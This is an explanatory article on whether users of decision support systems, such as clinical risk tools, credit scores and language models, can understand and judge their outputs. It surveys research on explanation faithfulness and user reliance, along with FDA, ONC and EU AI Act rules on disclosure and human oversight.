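# Interpretability of decision support systems: what users must be able to understand, and whether they can judge the output

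## What does it mean for a decision support system to be interpretable?

A decision support system is software that gives information, a risk estimate or a recommendation to the person making a decision. Doctors use them to choose drugs and to judge which patients are likely to get worse, lenders use them to assess loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Interpretability is the degree to which a given user can understand why a system gave an output, well enough for a given task. It matters because users remain responsible for their decisions even when they follow the system's output. A doctor can reject a bad drug recommendation only if she notices that it is bad.

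According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, traditional systems in medicine compare a patient's characteristics with a computerised store of medical knowledge and present the result to a clinician, who decides. Other systems compute their output without human intervention. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the examples of ad servers, sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance.

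The same program can support a decision or make it, depending on how it is used. A program that estimates the risk that a borrower defaults is decision support if a loan officer reads the estimate and then decides. If the bank's computer automatically rejects everyone above a cut-off, the program makes the decision. *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) points out that regulators often view clinical decision support as low risk because a human makes the final decision. That view assumes that the human can tell good advice from bad.

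### Four kinds of system

Decision support systems differ in how they get from input to output, and the method limits what anyone can explain afterwards. The oldest kind runs on coded rules. For example, a pharmacist decides that two drugs are dangerous together, a programmer codes this as a rule, and the system shows a warning whenever a doctor orders both. *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists drug interaction warnings and dosing alerts among the usual functions of clinical systems.

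A points score, such as the American credit score, adds up numbers for a handful of facts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO builds its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Each fact about the applicant, such as the number of late payments or the average age of the accounts, is sorted into a bin, and each bin has a weight. The weights add up to a total z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability. Anyone with the list of weights can redo the sum. A model is readable if, as here, a person can inspect its whole calculation.

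Machine-learned risk estimates can be much harder to follow. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools including MyRiskSurgery, which estimates the risk of complications after an operation. Part of MyRiskSurgery is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. A person can read one tree but would struggle to follow hundreds at once, so the tool displays the three inputs that contributed most to each estimate.

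Language models are the newest kind of decision support system. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* says they have reshaped health care in recent years. A doctor types in a patient's history, and the model returns several paragraphs of possible diagnoses with reasons. These reasons read like a colleague's, but they may not describe how the model arrived at the diagnoses, because it generates them in the same way as the rest of the text.

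### MYCIN, and what changed when models learned from data

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. They wrote the program's medical knowledge by hand as rules, based on what experts told them. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative and coccus-shaped, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if they were certain the conditions held.

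MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team then realized that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added HOW. The rules could be translated because they all drew on a library of only 60 building blocks, each with an English template. MYCIN also recorded which rules it had tried, which had succeeded, and why the others had failed.

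*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. When the system asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital (question 15), the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the purpose of the question (to determine the organism's category), three facts already established about the organism, and the rule it was applying: if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brought up the next rule, which used the category to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see the basis for an earlier finding. MYCIN gave the rule behind its conclusion about the organism's need for oxygen, along with the certainty of that conclusion, and reported that the doctor had entered the gram stain result himself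 at question 11.

These explanations displayed the rule that the program had run, so they could not misdescribe the calculation as long as the translation was sound.

MYCIN's explanations could still leave out most of what a person would want to know. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program did not contain this reason, so the WHY command could only display the rule. The order of the program's questions was often just the order in which somebody had typed in the rules. Clancey also found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought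 a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

When a model learns from data, a training procedure adjusts its numbers until its outputs fit past cases, and no expert writes the rules. *Biodiagnostics in an era of global pandemics* says that developers no longer need rules or expert input, but that the resulting systems cannot explain the reasons for their conclusions. The claim about explanation holds for large neural networks, where a printout of the whole calculation would be accurate but useless. It does not hold for every learned model, since anyone can read a credit score calculation that comes from logistic regression. Developers of large neural networks therefore add a post hoc explanation, which a separate step produces after the model has computed its output. Many of these explanations are feature attributions, which give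 each input a number for its contribution. For images, the equivalent is a heat map of the regions that mattered. Because a separate step produces the explanation, it can differ from the model's actual calculation, which could not happen in MYCIN.

### Four things a user may want to know

A person who asks for an explanation may want to know what the system is for, how it works in general, why it gave a particular output, or how often it is right in similar cases. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

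A model that Lipton describes shows why this fails. It predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

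Suppose a doctor is treating such a patient and the model gives a low estimate of the risk of death. If she asks why the estimate is low, "because of the asthma" is a true answer, but it does not tell her whether the patient is safe to send home. The model may have been very accurate on past patients, but she cannot tell from its accuracy that asthma plays a part, and the accuracy figure applies only while doctors go on treating such patients as before. Nor would she learn about the role of asthma from a general description, such as that the model learned from hospital records which characteristics go with death. She most needs to know precisely what the model predicts, which is death under the usual treatment, not the danger of leaving the patient untreated. Even then, she would not know how well the model predicts it.

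Overall accuracy can also mislead users because it is an average. Suppose that a model is right for 95 of 100 patients but wrong for two of the four who have a rare condition. A doctor who treats that condition should ignore the 95% figure, even though it is correct. Lipton adds that it matters whether the model fails on the same cases as people. If it does, nothing is lost by handing over control, but if it fails on cases that people get right, human supervision is worth keeping.

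Transparency means that information is available about a system's purpose, data, general method, test results (including accuracy) and limits. This information does not by itself explain why the system produced a particular output, and some users may not be able to understand it.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

Researchers do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and the reverse. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) found no consensus on the definition of explainability among experts, regulators and health professionals. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, still had to start by defining its own terms. It uses "interpretability" for how clear a model's inner functioning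 is, and does not mention a user.

Lipton had argued ten years earlier that the word "interpretability" covers several different ideas. He observed that people ask for interpretability when the quantity developers optimise leaves out something that matters. For example, a hiring algorithm ought to serve productivity, ethics and the law, but the last two are hard to quantify. People also hope for different things from an explanation: grounds for trust, clues about causes, some assurance that the model will work in new conditions, useful information for their own decision, or evidence of fairness.

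He then divided the properties that might meet these hopes into two groups, transparency and post hoc explanations. He uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how the model works, a narrower sense than the availability of information. It comes in three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part means something by itself, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Post hoc explanations may be useful without revealing how the model works at all.

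Given these distinctions, we can't simply call linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable, as people often do. Nobody can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and even a single weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may raise or lower the predicted risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without those inputs, vaccination is partly a proxy for frailty. Jia and colleagues also warn that health data often have more inputs than a person can keep in mind, which makes even supposedly interpretable models hard to understand.

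For Doshi-Velez and Kim, interpretability means being able to explain something, or show it, "in understandable terms to a human". They argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from measurable uncertainty. Their example is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation might reveal this omission, but error bars would not. They think explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when study and real use have validated the system well enough.

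The phrase "a human" doesn't specify which human, but the rest of their paper partly addresses this. They expect the need for explanation to vary with the user's expertise, the time available, which part of the problem is incomplete, and whether the user wants the reason for one output or the overall pattern. They also rank three ways of testing an explanation. The most direct is to give real users their real task and see whether the explanation helps, for example by letting them find more errors. A cheaper way is to give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The cheapest is to measure some formal property, such as the number of inputs, without involving people, which is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model.

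Whether a model is interpretable depends on who is using it, what they need to find out and how much time they have. If the pneumonia model were a short list of weights, a lung specialist with ten minutes to spare would probably notice something odd about the weight for asthma. A programmer could read the same line and see nothing wrong. A nurse with thirty seconds would not get that far, and a hospital ethicist who wants to compare groups of patients would need to see the pattern over thousands of cases. In a decision support system, an explanation should help clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, as Jia and colleagues say.

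### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the lack of this understanding. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell traces it to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, what she calls technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) explains the second source by noting that reading and writing code is a specialised skill.

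Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. If a company keeps a ten-line points score secret, publishing it solves the problem. MYCIN first displayed its rules in full, but in LISP, so doctors needed a translation. Neither publication nor training helps much against complexity. An engineer who can see every weight of a large neural network still cannot trace why one patient received a high score. A legal duty to disclose therefore addresses secrecy, but may leave users no better able to understand the system.

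### Plausible, faithful and correct

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed. An explanation can have much more of one than the other.

Mrs Hall is 71 and on a hospital ward with a chest infection. A learned model puts her risk of getting much worse within a day at 34 percent. Next to the figure, a panel lists her fast breathing and high blood lactate as reasons. These come from a second program, which learned to produce the sort of reasons that doctors write in their notes. The doctor is convinced, since these are the signs she would have looked for. Suppose an engineer then enters normal values for both, and the estimate drops only to 33 percent. He restores the real values and changes the time of the blood test order from 3 a.m. to 10 a.m., and the estimate falls to 9 percent. In the training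 data, staff ordered tests at night when they were worried about a patient, so the model learned to use the time of the order to estimate risk.

Lipton describes a similar system, in which one model chose actions and another learned to explain them from human players' explanations. He warns that such explanations may be unfaithful however plausible they appear. Here, the explanation misleads Mrs Hall's doctor into treating the estimate as an independent reading of the patient's condition, when it mostly reflects a colleague's worry, or her own if she ordered the test. A faithful panel would have shown "blood test ordered at 3 a.m.", which looks absurd but would have been more useful to her. She could not have discovered the problem by studying the panel, because testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

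Even when an explanation is faithful, an output that makes sense to the user can be wrong, because the user is judging it against their own beliefs. For example, a thirty-year-old man has chest pain after moving furniture. The system suggests a strained muscle and cites his age, the lifting and the tenderness over his ribs. It did rely on these factors, and the doctor agrees with all of them, but the man has a blood clot in his lung. An output can also be correct and make no sense to the user. The pneumonia model's lower risk for patients with asthma was correct for the care they were receiving, but it made no sense to anyone who did not know about that care.

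The two judgments often coincide because experts know a great deal, and this is the best reason to think explanations could help. But agreement with the user's beliefs is weakest as evidence where the user knows least, which is also where advice is most useful.

Validation checks a system's correctness by testing whether its outputs are accurate, and its use beneficial, for the people and places where it will be used. External validation does this with data from sites or periods that were not used to build the system. Both require many cases with known outcomes, which a doctor at one bedside does not have. Validation can show that about 34 of every 100 patients with an estimate of 34 percent got worse, but it cannot establish whether Mrs Hall will get worse.

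## What do laws and regulators require users to be able to understand?

In the United States, the regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a doctor could check its advice herself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Developers can sell the excluded software without the FDA clearance or approval that a device may need.

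The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the exemption. Software qualifies only if its intended purpose meets all four of the act's criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from other measuring systems.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
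3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

Much software does not qualify for the exemption because of the data it uses, however well its developer explains it. A program that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because those readings form a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result is medical information. Any program that analyses X-rays or heart traces is also a device, even if it adds a heat map to explain its output. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device too, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

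The law allows software whose advice no doctor can check, but such software is a device, and its developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. For exempt software, the doctor's review takes the place of the FDA's, so it matters a lot whether the doctor can actually check the advice.

### What a doctor needs for an independent review

The act does not specify what the doctor must see. The FDA recommends providing four kinds of information. Its guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach if it enables independent review.

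The developer should state the software's purpose, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The developer should also identify the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data need to be.

The most demanding item is a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It covers the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning. It describes the data so that a doctor can judge whether the data represent her patients and whether the developer followed good practice, such as keeping the validation data separate from the development data. It also reports clinical study results so that she can see in which groups of patients the algorithm performs unevenly or has not been tested.

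The last item is that the output should give the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown, such as a missing, corrupted or unexpected value. The FDA adds that it helps if the doctor can see how the software applied its logic to that patient. It expects an adequate account of the basis for the output even if the software is complex or proprietary. But it warns against overloading the doctor and suggests putting the information that matters most for the decision first.

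This list touches on all four things a user may want to know about a system. It is least specific about the reasons for a particular output, which are also the hardest to give for a learned model.

### A program that passes, and some that do not

One of the FDA's examples is a program for end-stage kidney disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. The program takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and lists treatment options based on practice guidelines. The developer states what the program is for, which doctors should use it and for which patients. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor should have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. The developer identifies the inputs and sets quality requirements so the program can extract the right data from the record.

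The program comes with a plain account of its development and validation. It names the guidelines, which must include enough detail about their own development and the clinical studies that support the treatment options. For each patient, the output shows how her details match the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

Suppose the program lists home dialysis as an option for a patient and shows which criteria she meets. Her doctor opens the guideline and reads that patients on home dialysis must be able to handle the equipment or have someone who can. He knows that she lives alone and has lost the use of her right hand, which is not among the program's inputs, so he rules the option out. He can check the output against the guideline because the program follows rules that people wrote, as MYCIN did. The guideline may also explain why a rule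 exists, which MYCIN's WHY command could not do.

A learned model is not based on a guideline that the doctor can read. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label states the program's purpose, users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still considers the program a device. Doctors cannot tell which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report. They do not know whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so they cannot judge whether the results apply elsewhere. They also cannot see which variables most influenced a recommendation.

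The FDA reaches opposite conclusions about two similar programs that search a database of clinical studies, one to rank cancer drugs and the other to rank depression treatments. The cancer program can be exempt because it gives doctors the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest matches or include the warnings on the treatments' labels.

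These examples show that the agency expects more than a general description. But a developer could try to fix the mammogram program by adding a panel that lists the key variables, and the guidance has no test of whether the model really used them. The panel in Mrs Hall's case wrongly listed her fast breathing and blood lactate as key variables.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption, however much information it provides. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also expects more automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what the system fails to flag, because she has no time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings for this second point.

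The FDA may therefore treat the same calculation differently depending on how soon the predicted event would occur. It does not intend to enforce its device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts such an event within the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. The guidance sets no general limit in hours, and some cases are less obvious. For example, the agency treats a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical. The system that estimated Mrs Hall's risk of getting much worse within a day would almost certainly be a device.

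The 2026 guidance is more lenient than its predecessor towards software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. The agency still considers that such an output fails the criterion on recommendations, because it directs the professional's judgment instead of informing it. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the act's criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means that it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. The legal definition has not changed. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

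This makes the doctor's own review more important, because if she sees one antibiotic instead of a ranked list of five, she has to think of the alternatives herself. The developer also initially decides when only one option is appropriate, and that judgment may itself be wrong.

### The duty to disclose "source attributes", and its removal

A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. According to HIT Consultant (2023), certified products supported more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. In December 2023 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, that required developers of certified software to disclose information about the predictive tools that came with it, so that clinicians would have a consistent set of facts about the algorithms they used.

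Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the duty had covered since January 2025. Users of a tool such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score had to have access to 31 "source attributes", including who built it and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and what plans the developer had for checking and updating it. The same rule made developers manage the risks of these tools.

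Almost all of this information describes the tool as a whole, not the reasons for one patient's score, but it could still have been useful to a doctor treating that patient. A doctor who read that a readmission score had never been validated on patients over 80 would have a reason to discount it for a patient of 86.

ONC has now abolished the duty. HHS proposed the deregulation on 29 December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed rule known as HTI-5. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. The final rule removes the requirements on source attributes and risk management, although ONC abandoned many of its other proposed cuts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward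 Course* (2026) confirms that the removal applies from the effective date and covers tools based on published evidence as well as predictive ones.

ONC's first reason, given in the proposal, was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Its second, given in the final rule, was that most clinical users did not engage with the feature, a claim National Law Review reports was based on developers' accounts. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

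These arguments are partly about different readers. A doctor may never open a page on training data that the hospital committee choosing the software reads closely. Low engagement among clinical users is evidence that the pages did little to help them care for patients, but not that the pages were of little use to the committee. The evidence of low engagement also comes from developers, who had to do the work of providing the pages.

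Developers may continue to publish the information, and hospitals can require it in their contracts. The FDA's rules still apply. They give developers who want to keep a predictive tool outside device regulation a reason to describe its purpose, data and validation, because the agency recommends much the same information for independent review. ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosure duties.

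### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 (Regulation 2024/1689) covers many fields, including credit, hiring, education, public benefits, policing and the courts. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the act lists their use, as it does credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates. In the act as adopted, this second group includes many medical devices. The act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The deployer is usually the hospital or bank, not the doctor or loan officer who works there.

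Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, what may affect that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the measures for human oversight.

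Several other items are conditional. The provider must describe performance for particular groups of people, and the training and test data, "when appropriate". It must describe the system's ability to supply information that explains an output "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not clearly oblige a provider to explain each output. A bank might interpret a credit score appropriately if it knows what the score predicts, for whom and with what error rate, even if nobody can trace how the model reached it. Whether that is enough will depend on the task, technical standards and eventually the courts.

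Article 14 turns to the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits properly and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
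- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

This goes further than disclosure because it describes what people should be able to do. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer who understands a score but would lose her bonus by overriding it might lack the authority the act requires.

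The act is weaker on automation bias. It calls for people to remain aware of the tendency, but awareness doesn't necessarily remove it. The article also doesn't specify what share of wrong outputs an overseer should catch, or how to measure this.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

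### The rights of the person decided about

A loan officer needs to understand a credit score before deciding, so that she can judge whether to rely on it. The applicant usually learns of the score afterwards and wants to know whether he can challenge the decision. EU law gives him separate rights, which the lender does not satisfy just by ensuring that the officer understands the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that people make with a system's help, but only for the uses listed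 in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Many medical systems are high-risk because they are regulated products and are not listed in Annex III, although emergency triage systems are. A patient whose doctor followed the advice of an unlisted system would generally have no claim under Article 86.

An older right, in Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows people to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision can still fall into this category if a human signs off on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated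 decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

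The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

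An explanation of this kind may help an applicant but not a loan officer. Suppose the company tells an applicant he would have passed if it had not recorded an unpaid bill from 2021. He knows he paid the bill, so he can contest the decision. The officer has no receipt to check the record against. She would learn more from the rate at which applicants with his score fail to repay, but that rate would not help him identify what to contest.

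The Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the explanation must also be faithful to the calculation. A plausible list of reasons that played no part in the calculation would not meet this standard, but an authority or court could not tell from the list alone that the reasons were not used.

### What clinicians say they need

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024. They asked what information clinicians wanted, then showed them three documents about the same model. The first was a Model Card, a format developers use among themselves. The second was Model Facts, a short summary for clinicians modelled on drug labels. The third was based on TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting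 prediction models in scientific papers.

Clinicians most wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it included and whom the developers had left out. One clinician said that if all the patients in the data had cancer with the same stage of lymph node spread, he would wonder whether the model suited a patient at the next stage. The FDA also recommends that doctors be able to judge whether the data represent their patients. The AI Act requires information about the data only when appropriate.

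Mingels and colleagues report that some users misapplied the INFLUENCE tool, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. These users applied it to the choice of first treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. A clear statement of intended use, which both the FDA and the AI Act call for, addresses this mistake if users read it.

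Accuracy figures were harder for the clinicians to use. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. One clinician said a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor if it had the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for his question. Another could work out what such figures meant but not whether they were good. The clinicians preferred figures tied to the point at which they would change a treatment. AUC seems to count as an accuracy metric under Article 13, so a provider could report accuracy in a form many users cannot apply.

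Both groups wanted specific warnings about misuse, but they disagreed about how strictly the software should enforce them. Some experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope. One clinician replied that some people in their sixties function like eighty-year-olds, and that a doctor should judge such cases. Clinicians also worried that they would tire of pop-up warnings and stop reading them.

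The clinicians mainly wanted to know whom a model works for and how well, which are questions about validation. None of the four themes in the interviews was about why a model gave a particular output. Clinicians may still find such explanations useful, since the researchers showed them documents about a model as a whole, which probably steered the conversation. The sample was also small and drawn from specialist hospitals, and 18 of the 26 invited clinicians did not take part. The researchers think that many participants knew too little about AI to express their needs fully.

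Still, the interviews suggest another explanation for ONC's evidence of low engagement. Many clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model. They wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail on demand, and they liked the first page of Model Facts best. They might therefore ignore a long list of attributes but still want some of the information in it. The FDA's examples of exempt software, however, assume that doctors have enough time and training to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. The agency lets developers put much of this information in the labelling, and the AI Act lets providers put it in the instructions for use, but a busy doctor may not look in either place.

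### Disclosure without a measure of error detection

The rules call for information about the software's purpose, data, accuracy and limits, and in some cases for an explanation of how it handled a particular patient's case. An inspector can check whether a developer has supplied this information. It is harder to check whether the information enables anyone to notice bad advice, which is the legal purpose of the doctor's review.

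To test whether an explanation helps doctors judge the software's advice, one could give 50 doctors realistic cases in which the software is sometimes wrong, and show the explanation to only some of them. One would then compare how often the two groups follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Researchers run such experiments on automation bias, but the rules do not require them.

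The FDA comes closest when it says that developers may need to carry out usability testing "in some cases" to evaluate whether their software allows independent review. It does not specify which cases, what the test should measure or what result would be good enough. A usability test might establish that doctors can find and understand the list of inputs, even if it included no wrong recommendations. The act's criterion is the software's intended purpose, so a developer can argue from the design and labelling that doctors are able to review the advice, without showing that they do.

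ONC's certification programme had a criterion on safety-enhanced design that called for summative testing, in which people try out a finished product. According to National Law Review, the HTI-5 rule removes the testing and reporting provisions and lets developers attest that they comply.

Article 14 of the AI Act rightly calls for overseers to be able to detect anomalies and override outputs, but neither it nor Article 13 sets a detection rate or requires a trial with users. A provider could write clear instructions, warn of automation bias and include an override button without learning whether loan officers ever press it when the score is wrong.

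## How well do users notice that advice is wrong?

A doctor who follows good advice may have judged it well, or she may simply follow all advice. Researchers can tell the difference if they give her cases with known answers and record three things each time: her first answer, the advice, and her final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the ways of scoring these records. Two of the measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, concern cases where the user and the advice disagree at first and one of them is right:

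- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the advice, out of those where she was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user held firm, out of those where she was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose Dr Reid answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays. In 60 cases, her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. She changes her answer in 45 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 45/60 = 0.75. In another 40 cases, her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. She keeps her answer in 28 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 28/40 = 0.70. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both measures. The table compares Dr Reid with a colleague, Dr Moss, and with two people who don't judge the advice at all.

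| User | Switches when advice is right (of 60) | Switches when advice is wrong (of 40) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Reid | 45 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 73 |
| Dr Moss | 33 | 24 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 49 |
| Always obeys | 60 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Dr Reid and Dr Moss each follow the advice in 57 of the 100 disagreements. But Dr Reid switches far more often when the advice is right (75%) than when it is wrong (30%). Dr Moss switches slightly more often when it is wrong, and would have done better to follow the advice every time. The table also shows that a person can get a perfect score on either measure without looking at the X-rays, so both measures are needed.

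Both measures leave out cases where the user and the advice agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can tell in such cases whether the user relied on the advice or just thought the same. The measures therefore miss a dangerous kind of case, where a doctor's first answer is wrong and the advice confirms her error by making the same mistake.

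How much users say they trust a system is a poor guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if the correlation were perfect, the ratings would show only how often people follow advice, not whether they follow it in the right cases.

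Most research that measures reliance properly tests lay people. Of the 22 suitable studies Raees and Papangelis found, 20 tested novices. Lay people often miss errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received AI advice without explanations overrode it in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. In experiments with doctors, the advice often appears alongside the case, so researchers can't record the doctors' answers before they see the advice. Researchers then have to compare how well doctors do with right advice and with wrong advice.

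### Wrong advice about a single case

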